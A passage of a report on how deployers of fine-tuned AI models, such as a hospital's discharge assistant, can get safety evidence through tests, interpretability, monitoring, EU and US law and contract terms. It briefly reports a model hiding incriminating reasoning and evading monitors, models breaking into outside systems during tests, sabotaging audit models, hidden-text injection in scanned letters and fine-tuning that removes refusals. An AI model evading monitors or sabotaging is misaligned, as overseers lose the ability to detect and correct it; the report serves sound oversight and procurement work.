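A second stage would measure the property that all 16 benchmarks left out by testing the doctors and the software together. The hospital would put known errors, such as a doubled dose, into some practice drafts and count how many the doctors catch before signing. It could run this test with and without links from each dose to the record.

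A trial can easily miss rare failures. If clinicians check 600 drafts and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, which would mean 30 dangerous drafts a month in a hospital group with 6,000 discharges a month. They also know they are in a trial and may read more carefully than they will six months later. Faults that depend on an unusual cue may not appear in one month. The hospital should therefore keep using planted faults alongside the ordinary records, since it can make the planted faults as frequent as it likes.

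### Comparing the two models' internals

An evaluator with the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one can look for changes inside the model that no test prompt happened to bring out. One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. The comparison has four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the same texts through both models and records their activations.
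2. The autoencoder converts the activations into features.
3. The evaluator ranks the features by how much fine-tuning changed them.
4. For the features that changed most, the evaluator examines what kind of text activates them, then strengthens or weakens them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* applies this approach to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Training its autoencoders took 500 million activations, so a small supplier would probably want to use existing autoencoders. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also links the misbehaviour to such internal features.

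Newer tools produce answers in words. Anthropic has trained language models to answer questions about their own activations, and tested whether these models could uncover misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. It has also developed an add-on that gets a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning, and it works on models tuned in very different ways. To evaluate such tools, Anthropic released 56 models with hidden behaviours built in.

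These methods are promising, but they can't show that a model is aligned. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

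An evaluator can find evidence of a bad mechanism but can hardly prove that none exists. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* calls this "incredibly hard", because the evaluator may have missed the mechanism. A suspicious change is therefore a good reason to run more tests, but a comparison that finds nothing unusual should reassure a deployer only a little. The comparison also shows only what fine-tuning changed, so a fault that the base model already had, like most of the bias in the lending model, may not stand out.

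Experienced people still do much of the useful auditing work. In one Anthropic experiment, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were trying to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But five models is a small sample, and the sabotage was designed to be overt. The January issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that the automated agents missed subtle sabotage when they worked alone, so a person had to read the transcripts.

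The hospital's vendor could give an outside evaluator both sets of weights for this comparison. But a few days of a specialist's time would probably be better spent on the rejected drafts and the training log, unless the tests have already shown something strange.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring covers requests that nobody thought to test. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring can detect. OpenAI now monitors every request in which outside customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools, and says this takes significant computing power. A deployer of a fine-tuned open-weight model has no such monitoring unless the supplier provides it or the deployer builds it.

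The monitor should examine what the system did and treat the model's written reasoning as additional evidence. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor did and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But according to Forkast, Astra was easier to monitor than its predecessor when the monitor was given only its actions. Deployers of agents should therefore keep complete logs of tool calls and their results.

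A model is also a poor monitor of its own work. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which models were up to five times more likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own previous turn. A separate model, or an ordinary program if one is enough, is a better monitor.

The hospital could use a program to compare every dose in a draft with the patient's record before the doctor sees it. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 drafts contain a dangerous dose, and that the program catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the sound drafts. It would flag about 208 drafts, and eight of them would be dangerous. Someone would have to read 26 flagged drafts, on average, to find each dangerous one, and two dangerous drafts would still get through. A pharmacist should also check a random sample of the drafts that the program passed, because otherwise the hospital would never learn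 what the program misses.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that measures such as clicks, speed and completed tasks show whether a system serves the deployer's goals, but not whether users can check its work. The number of corrections is also ambiguous, because if doctors change fewer drafts each month, the drafts may be improving or the doctors may have stopped reading them closely. Planting an occasional error in the drafts would show whether doctors still read them closely, provided someone removes any error they miss before the summary leaves the hospital.

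Reviewing logs afterwards can miss serious events. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The automated search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident when it reviewed them later. UK AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

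Even a monitor that works perfectly may report an error only after the patient has taken the medicine. The hospital should run its most important checks before the doctor signs, and doctors should be ready to write the summaries themselves as soon as a check starts failing.

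## What must suppliers disclose by law, and what must the contract add?

Almost every check described so far depends on the supplier's cooperation, which the law seldom requires. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to share information about their models, but mainly with other companies that build AI products. Organisations that only use the finished product get much less. US state laws on the most powerful models cover almost no fine-tuning suppliers. A deployer that wants the evidence file, a warning before the model changes or permission to run its own tests will usually need to write these into the contract.

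### What EU law gives a deployer

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, such as Llama or GPT, can do many kinds of task. It becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. In a typical purchase, the base-model developer is the provider of the model, the supplier is the provider of the system, and the customer is the deployer.

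Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Annex XII lists what it must cover, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of weights, its input and output formats, its licence, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The documentation must help the recipient understand what the model can and can't do, but the list doesn't include safety test results. The documentation also describes the original model, so it would be out of date for a fine-tuned one.

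This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since August 2026. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The hospital's vendor, which tuned an open-weight model, may therefore have received only what the developer chose to publish.

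Deployers have a direct right to information only if the system is "high-risk", a legal category that doesn't match the three risk levels proposed earlier. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as hiring or lending, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives credit scoring, CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery as examples.

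Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy and robustness found in testing, known circumstances that could create risks, the human oversight the system needs, and any changes the provider has planned. These instructions are the closest thing to an evidence file that a deployer can demand by law. But Article 13 doesn't require a comparison with the base model, the result for each prompt, sample outputs, or a statement of who paid for the tests.

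These rights also do not apply yet. In July 2026 an EU law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm Orrick says in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that an Annex III system already on the market by 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), describes the condition as significant changes to the system's design. A supplier that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 might therefore not have to give its private customers instructions until it makes a major change to the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

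Technical standards are late too. A supplier that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Deployers can't yet point to an agreed European method for testing accuracy or robustness.

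### Article 25 and who can use it

Article 25 deals with companies that depend on each other's technology. Its benefits go only to companies that are legally the provider of a high-risk system, although it mentions much of what deployers want, including failure modes, access for testing and written agreements.

A company can become a provider without building anything from scratch. Under the text in European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider then has to help the new one. Since the July amendments, that help explicitly includes, where relevant:

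- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system complies;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can also protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, as other EU and national laws allow.

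Article 25(4) covers companies that supply a model, tool or service for use in someone else's high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so a company that sells a fine-tuned model for such a system is clearly included. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

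| Duty | Who owes it | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53: documentation for a general-purpose model | The model's provider, unless the open-source exemption applies | A company that builds the model into its own system |
| Article 13: instructions for use | The provider of a high-risk system | The system's deployers |
| Article 25(2): failure modes, documentation and access for testing | The system's original provider, unless it ruled out high-risk use | The company that has become the new provider |
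| Article 25(4): a written agreement on information and access | The supplier of a model, tool or service used in a high-risk system | The provider of that system |

Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2). Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that the parties can't waive the duty once a supplier is covered, but recommends limiting it to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system and letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(4) contains neither limit. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading of the duty.

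Schnurr also points out that a supplier can decline requests that aren't needed to meet a specific legal obligation. The more a component influences the system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it. By that measure, a company that buys a fine-tuned model as the core of its product can ask for a lot, including how the supplier tested the model.

The trade-secret paragraph in Article 25 mentions paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4. Schnurr relies instead on recital 88, part of the Act's introduction, which says that suppliers' cooperation should not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves, so the parties should agree on confidentiality in the contract.

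#### Three purchases

A bank that buys a fine-tuned model and builds its own credit-scoring system around it is the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, the bank can use Article 25(4) to require its supplier to agree in writing on the information and access the bank needs. If the bank instead buys a finished credit-scoring product under the vendor's name, it is a deployer. The vendor then has the Article 25(4) right against its model suppliers, but the bank is entitled only to the instructions for use.

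A retailer that licenses a general-purpose assistant and turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes a provider because it has changed the system's purpose. If the assistant's terms forbid high-risk uses, the original provider doesn't have to help, so the retailer would have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the law is less clear when personnel staff merely ask the assistant to summarise and compare CVs. A deployer should therefore check the supplier's terms before it lets anyone use a general product for hiring, lending or exam marking.

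The hospital may not benefit from any of these duties. Annex III doesn't list discharge summaries, and software intended only to help with paperwork is probably not a medical device. The assistant may therefore not be "high-risk" in law, even though its mistakes could kill a patient. If the vendor advertises it as a tool for choosing or checking doses, it may well count as a medical device. Even then, the hospital's right as a deployer to receive instructions would not begin until August 2028.

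#### Guidance still to come

The Commission promised to explain how these duties work in practice but appears not to have done so yet. In September 2025, its AI Office told EU countries that it planned separate guidance on duties along the value chain (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems*, 2025). In a notice, the Commission scheduled this guidance and guidelines on substantial modification for 2026 (reposted by the European Office of Cyprus as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*).

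In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball). But Schnurr still described the value-chain guidelines as forthcoming in June, and in August they were missing from the list of Commission guidance in *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. A contract signed now should let either party reopen the information terms when the value-chain guidelines appear.

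### Why fine-tuning rarely makes a supplier a model provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a supplier that changes a general-purpose model is very unlikely to become the provider of a new model and owe the documentation under Article 53. That happens only if the change uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

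Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. About two of these process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore approximately

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. Take a model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a supplier that fine-tunes it on 100 million:

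- original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations;
- one third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations;
- fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The threshold is 50,000 times the computation used for the fine-tuning. To reach it, the supplier would have to train the model on five trillion tokens. Training an adapter takes even less computation than the formula suggests, because most of the weights stay fixed. If the supplier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is one third of 10²³ operations, about 800 times what the supplier used.

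Safety can change with far less training than that. Guo and colleagues broke Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with only 100 harmless examples. If the examples averaged 500 tokens and the model saw each one once, that took about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The threshold, one third of the model's original training on roughly 15 trillion tokens, would be about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or 100 million times as many. With ten passes through the examples, the threshold would still be ten million times higher than the amount used.

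Suppliers whose fine-tuning exceeds the EU threshold only have to document their changes and the new training data. The Commission set the threshold high to spare small developers. A supplier's statement that its fine-tuning is "below the EU threshold" is therefore almost certainly true, but it doesn't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Later guidance could lower the threshold, but only an enormous reduction would affect ordinary fine-tuning.

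#### A different test for high-risk systems

The Act also has a "substantial modification" test for high-risk systems, which does take behaviour into account. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Schnurr's examples of changes that could qualify include fine-tuning on different data, adding tools, replacing a filter and reducing human oversight.

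The line between routine maintenance and a substantial change is often unclear. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the model inside its hiring software with a newer version, which significantly changes the software's accuracy. Whether that change is substantial depends partly on what the vendor anticipated at the start. A change within the vendor's plan may not need a new assessment, so vendors have a reason to describe their planned changes broadly. Deployers should read the part of the instructions that describes planned changes closely, and ask for test results after those changes as well.

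A deployer can also make a substantial modification itself. If it retrains a high-risk product on its own records, it may become the provider and take over the vendor's legal duties. A contract that lets the deployer tune the product should specify who must carry out any new assessment.

### Why the US frontier laws miss most suppliers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these target the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the supplier in the example above used 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the threshold is about 2.4 million times higher. The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

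New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hospitals will almost never qualify under any of the three laws.

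These laws can still help a deployer indirectly. If the base model comes from a large laboratory, its safety framework will be public, and the deployer can read how the laboratory tests for extreme risks. But the laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and an audit of the laboratory won't show how the supplier's later training changed the model. Government buyers can ask for more through their purchasing rules, as US federal agencies do under Vought's memo.

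### Rules for health care and finance

Sector rules mostly apply to the organisation that uses a product or the maker of a regulated device. They seldom require a supplier to hand over alignment tests, but they give some deployers a strong reason to demand them.

If health care software is a medical device, EU law requires its maker to have clinical evidence for the intended use, and official guidance gives examples of software changes that count as significant. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker doesn't need a new approval for each change. A hospital that buys such a product should ask for the plan, because it shows which updates could arrive without another official review. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission can limit the AI Act's duties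 for medical devices where product law already gives equivalent protection.

For software that isn't a medical device, hospitals have voluntary guidance, such as the Joint Commission's. The discharge assistant is probably in this category, so the hospital would have to negotiate its own protection.

Banks and insurers in the EU have more bargaining power. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets mandatory terms for their technology service contracts. A hosted model would normally count as a technology service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the institution rights of access, inspection and audit, require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service, and provide a way for the institution to leave. These rules concern reliability and security, so the institution still has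 to state in the contract that an audit may include alignment tests.

Lenders also remain responsible for their decisions when a vendor's model helps make them. US law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit and bars discrimination on grounds such as sex or religion. Seth and colleagues tested a lending model that justified decisions by those attributes. Using such a model would expose a lender to legal claims even if the supplier had broken no AI law. A lender therefore needs fair-lending test results for the delivered checkpoint before using it.

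### Terms for the contract

DLA Piper says AI contracts need to cover subjects including documentation, testing, model updates, failure modes, and audit rights. For a fine-tuned model, the six most important terms are a named checkpoint, delivery of the evidence file, notice of changes, a right to test, triggers for new tests, and remedies.

#### Name the checkpoint

If a contract describes the product only by its brand name, the supplier can replace the model and still deliver what it promised. The contract should attach the component manifest and define the product by it, for example:

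*"The Product consists of the components listed in Schedule 1, each identified by its hash or exact version. A change to any listed component is a change to the Product."*

The schedule should also name the host and include the usage policy that applies, with its date. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored tied its content policy to a particular model version, so a company can change the rules for a model without changing the model.

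#### Make the evidence file part of the delivery

An evidence file that arrives during the sales process may have no legal force, because many contracts exclude statements made before signing. The contract should list the file as a deliverable, and the deployer shouldn't accept or pay for the product until it has received the file and finished its own tests.

The supplier should guarantee that the file is accurate, describes the checkpoint in the schedule, and discloses every test and checkpoint the deployer asked about. The supplier controls these facts. The deployer can also set a maximum failure rate on an agreed test and specify the number of prompts and the judge. Both terms are more useful than a general guarantee that the model is "safe".

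#### Require notice before changes

Public release notes are a poor substitute for notice of changes. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample published a changelog, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. The companies documented launches and price changes much better than changes in how existing models behaved.

The contract should require the supplier to give notice before making a change, perhaps 30 days for a new checkpoint. The notice should list the components that will change, give their new hashes, explain the reason and include the new test results. The contract can allow urgent changes, such as security fixes, without advance notice if the supplier reports them within a day or two and tests the product afterwards.

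The supplier also needs time to react when other companies change the models or services it depends on. Cohere stopped serving one of its models in September 2025, but AWS kept it available until August 2026, so the notice a customer gets can depend on the host. The contract should require the supplier to pass on any announcement that the base model or the host's service will change or end.

#### Secure the right to test

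A deployer may need permission to test a product it has paid for. Six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be used to restrict it. Cohere's terms forbid using the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Together AI, which hosts models, also bans competitive analysis and benchmarking.

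Companies do enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and news reports named benchmarking among the concerns. The clauses are aimed mainly at competitors, and a hospital that checks its own software is an unlikely target, but the contract should still expressly allow the deployer and its evaluator to run safety tests, repeat them after changes, and share the results with regulators and affected customers. The supplier should confirm that its own agreements with the laboratory and the host permit this.

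The contract should also forbid the supplier from training on the deployer's test material, including prompts, or adjusting the product to it, and should set a date for deleting it.

#### Pass the duties up the chain

The deployer usually has no contract with the base-model developer or the hosting company. Schnurr recommends that information be passed along the existing contracts, with each company obtaining what it needs from its own supplier. The deployer can write this into its contract by making the supplier responsible for getting the necessary information and permissions. A small supplier can't force a large laboratory to change its standard terms, so it should at least tell the deployer which promises it couldn't obtain.

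### When the supplier must test again

Laws and contracts often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own consequence.

A capability trigger applies when a model's scores on a set of benchmarks change by more than a fixed amount, when its refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The supplier must then evaluate the model again in full. A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond their normal variation, even though the model's name is the same. The supplier must then update its documentation. A component trigger applies when the supplier changes something around the model, such as its system prompt, filters, document search, tools or reasoning budget. The supplier must record and disclose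 the change within a set time.

Abraham and Bucknall designed the triggers for regulating hosted models and describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations only. The triggers need some changes to work in a contract. The parties can't use a capability trigger to decide whether to test a new checkpoint, because they won't know how far the scores have moved until after the test. The contract should therefore require new tests after any change to the weights, however small the supplier considers it. The parties can then use the threshold to determine whether the deployer has to accept the new version.

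In a high-risk purchase, component changes also require retesting as well as disclosure, but the supplier doesn't have to repeat every test. If the supplier changes how the software reads scanned letters, it can rerun the tests that use scanned letters and a small sample of the rest.

The hospital could use these terms:

| Trigger | Example | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Retraining on this year's records, a safety repair or a quantized copy | Repeat all the before-and-after tests; the hospital then runs its faulty records before the new version goes live |
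| Changed component | A new system prompt, filter, reasoning setting or letter scanner | Give notice and repeat the tests that the change could affect |
| Drift without an announced change | The monthly comparison of drafts exceeds the agreed limit | Provide a current manifest within two working days and explain the difference |
| Serious failure | A signed summary contains an invented dose | Investigate the cause, add similar cases to the tests and report the results |
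| New use or surroundings | The hospital adds a children's ward, or another program starts feeding data to the assistant | Test the new conditions with the hospital before routine use begins |

The last trigger is necessary because a product can fail even if it hasn't changed. Schnurr gives the example of four hospital systems that pass results to each other. When one vendor recalibrates its risk score, the systems that use the score may receive values outside the range their makers tested. Only the hospital can see all these connections, so it should be responsible for telling the vendor about them.

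The hospital can set the limit for drift by repeating the monthly comparison several times before launch, when it knows that nothing has changed, and seeing how much the results vary. If an unchanged product would exceed the limit once in 100 checks, monthly checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 11% of years. That is tolerable if the first step after an alarm is only to ask for a manifest.

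Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies may optimise for a fixed set of reference prompts while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders a private set. The contract should therefore name the kinds of behaviour to test and let the deployer replace some of the prompts for each round of testing.

### Remedies

A right to evidence is worth little if nothing happens when the evidence is bad or late. Terminating the contract is often too drastic to be a believable threat, since the deployer may depend on the product. A series of smaller remedies works better:

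1. The deployer can refuse a new version that fails the agreed tests and keep using the old one.
2. If a failing version is already live, the supplier must restore the last accepted version within a fixed time, perhaps one working day.
3. The deployer can suspend the service without paying for it until the supplier corrects the fault and repeats the tests.
4. If the supplier misses the deadline, the deployer can end the contract, recover fees it has paid in advance and get help moving to another product.

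The second remedy requires the supplier to store old versions with their prompts and settings and keep them ready to run. A supplier that tuned a closed model may not be able to do this after the laboratory retires the base model. For such models, the contract should let the deployer leave without penalty before the retirement date if the replacement fails its tests.

The contract should distinguish between model failures and misleading conduct by the supplier. A single bad draft within the agreed failure rate may not be a breach. Supplying false test results or updating the model without telling the deployer is a breach even if no one is harmed, and should allow the deployer to terminate immediately. Any cap on the supplier's liability should be higher for these breaches than for ordinary faults, or should not apply to them.

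Each party should pay for the tests it makes necessary. The supplier would pay for new tests after its own updates, and the deployer would pay for tests of changes it requested. This discourages suppliers from releasing frequent updates that bring little benefit.

### Using the EU's model clauses

Deployers can use existing model clauses as a starting point for their contracts. In March 2025 a Commission-backed community of public buyers published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and audits. They were written for public bodies, but private companies can adapt them. They are separate from the voluntary terms that the AI Office may develop under Article 25(4) for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their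 suppliers.

The hospital could start with the full version of the clauses even if its assistant isn't legally high-risk, because a contract can require more than the law does. The clauses leave price, intellectual property and liability to the main contract, and they predate the July 2026 amendments, so someone has to check their references to the Act. Because they are written for AI systems in general, a buyer of a fine-tuned model still needs to add terms that name the checkpoint, require a comparison with the base model and set the triggers for new tests.

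Small deployers often have to accept a supplier's standard terms, but they can compare suppliers' terms before they buy. Three terms are worth insisting on even for a low-risk use: a fixed version name, notice before the supplier changes or withdraws that version, and permission to test. If the supplier won't agree to give notice, the deployer can run a short test every month and avoid building anything it couldn't move to another model.

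## Where do suppliers refuse, and which refusals are justified?

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, but those reasons seldom justify leaving the deployer's question unanswered. A vendor that can't show the hospital its training records can still show how the finished assistant handles invented records. A refusal is justified if sharing the item would do real harm and the supplier offers the best substitute it can. No supplier has a good reason to withhold which version it tested, how many prompts it used or who ran the tests, because a competitor or attacker could do very little with that information.

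### Trade secrets

Many fine-tuned products are built on open-weight models that anyone can download. The supplier's own contribution may be a few thousand well-chosen examples, a reward function and the knowledge of which settings work. A rival with these could quickly rebuild the product. So could a customer with enough data of its own, and a hospital group probably has more discharge records than its vendor. A confidentiality agreement gives limited protection, because the supplier would struggle to prove that a former customer had used its methods. EU and US law also protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

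These are good reasons to refuse the full dataset, the training scripts and the reward function's code. They don't apply to test results, because a failure rate doesn't reveal how the supplier trained the model. Schnurr notes that suppliers may consider performance figures sensitive too, but a confidentiality agreement is enough protection because nobody can build a product from a failure rate. A vendor that advertises a 98% refusal rate also can't reasonably claim that the test behind it is secret.

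For the training itself, the deployer can accept a plain description of what the reward function rewards, and an outside evaluator can read the training log. A supplier could call almost anything a trade secret, so the deployer should ask it to list each item it withholds and explain how a competitor could use that item.

### Personal and client data

The hospital's vendor may have trained its model on another hospital's records under an agreement that forbids showing them to anyone. Removing names may not protect the patients, since a rare disease, a date and a town can together identify someone. The hospital should want its vendor to refuse to share the records, because it would expect the same protection for its own.

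Buyers often impose this secrecy themselves. In March 2026, the US General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for federal agencies, published a draft AI clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have required contractors to treat any model they fine-tuned for the government, and the associated data, as the government's confidential information.

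Privacy justifies a vendor's refusal to share the training records themselves, but the vendor can provide a data summary and invented examples instead. It should also test whether the model repeats its training data, by giving the model the opening lines of several hundred training records and counting how often it continues with real details. Privacy is no reason to refuse this test, because the vendor can run it and report only the count.

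### Evidence the supplier doesn't have

A company that fine-tuned someone else's model can't hand over the original developer's safety data or control when the developer withdraws a model. GSA accepted the lack of control over withdrawal in its final clause. When another company controls a model's retirement, the contractor has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*).

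In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A supplier that had promised its customers 30 days to evaluate a replacement would have had 31 days to build and test one.

The objection is much weaker for test results, because the supplier can run the same tests on the base model and the tuned one. It can also forward what the developer has published and list the questions it asked the developer, with the replies. A supplier that never asked has a much weaker excuse for not having answers. Even a refusal from the developer is useful, because it shows the deployer where it needs to do its own testing.

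### Secret test questions

A private safety test can take months to write and loses its value once the questions circulate. Buyers protect their own tests for the same reason. GSA's March draft treated the government's benchmarks as government data, so contractors could not train on them. The draft also didn't require the government to reveal its methods.

The supplier can reasonably keep most of the test questions secret, but the deployer needs to see some of them to judge the test. Letting the deployer choose them is safest, but if many customers do this, the supplier ends up revealing much of the test. If 20 customers each pick 50 questions at random from a test of 1,000, the supplier will reveal about 64% of it. Instead, one customer or an outside evaluator could draw 50 questions at random for each version of the product. The supplier would show the same 50 to every customer and replace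 them before the next version. It could give the topic and score for each of the other 950.

GSA's second draft, published in June, would have addressed a similar problem by requiring the government to tell a contractor enough, in confidence, to understand why it had been judged non-compliant, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A supplier that uses a secret test to sell its product should accept the same principle. If it won't reveal even a small sample of the test, the deployer should give the score no weight.

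### Failures that attackers could use

A working attack on a live product endangers every customer, and the supplier can't recall the details once it has sent them to 40 companies. The same attack may work on other products built from the same base model. Schnurr says security vulnerabilities may be too sensitive to share directly with customers.

This is probably the strongest objection, but it covers only part of the failure list, and only for a limited time. An assistant can invent a dose without anyone attacking it, so the vendor should report such errors in full. For an attack, the deployer needs to know the type and success rate, and needs a way to protect itself in the meantime. If hidden text in a scanned letter can change a discharge summary, the vendor must warn the hospital so it can stop submitting scanned letters, but the hospital doesn't need the exact text.

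The supplier can share more once it has fixed the fault. The contract should set a deadline for sharing the details, because otherwise a supplier could keep a fault secret by never fixing it. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which is a reasonable starting point.

### Fear of liability

A supplier's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible, because its test results could be used against it. Suppose two vendors' assistants both leave a medicine out of 2% of drafts, but only one vendor tests its product, finds the problem and tells the hospital. If an omission harms a patient, that vendor's report is evidence that it knew about the fault, and there is no such report against the other vendor. In some sales, a factual statement about a product can also become a warranty, so a supplier may worry that a reported failure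 rate will be treated as a promise.

A contract can largely solve the warranty problem by separating the accuracy of the report from the product's future performance:

*"The Supplier warrants that Schedule 2 accurately records the tests it describes. These results are not a promise that the Product will fail at the same rate in use."*

The supplier can also reasonably ask for time to correct a fault and for a limit on what it might owe. GSA conceded both in its June draft for contractors that failed to meet its political-neutrality rules. Contractors would owe the cost of removing their system only if they didn't fix the problem after written notice. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause caps removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

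The vendor's fear that a report would prove it knew about a problem is harder to remove. An agreement between the vendor and the hospital doesn't bind an injured patient, and a court can order either of them to produce confidential documents. But a vendor that avoids testing isn't safe either, because a court may decide that a careful company would have tested. The report also gives the hospital a chance to catch the error before it reaches a patient. Reading it creates some risk for the hospital, which would then know about the omissions too and would have trouble defending a decision to ignore them. This objection justifies careful wording and limits on liability, but it doesn't justify withholding the results.

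### The cost to small suppliers

Suppose a ten-person supplier has 40 customers, and each sends a different questionnaire that takes two days to answer. Answering them all would take 80 working days, more than a third of one employee's year. A large competitor can give the work to a separate department, so heavy demands could push deployers towards bigger suppliers whose products are no safer. Schnurr warns that many broad requests can also delay answers to the important ones.

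A supplier can save most of the time it spends answering customers' requests for evidence by preparing one file for each release and giving it to every customer. If the file takes ten days to prepare and each customer's remaining questions take half a day, the total for 40 customers is 30 days. A supplier that tunes a separate model for each customer will save less, because it has to test every model. Deployers that want additional tests should pay for them.

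Cost therefore justifies refusing custom questionnaires and expensive audits, but not the basic file. A supplier that can't afford to run a few public tests shouldn't sell its model for high-risk work.

### Terms that forbid testing

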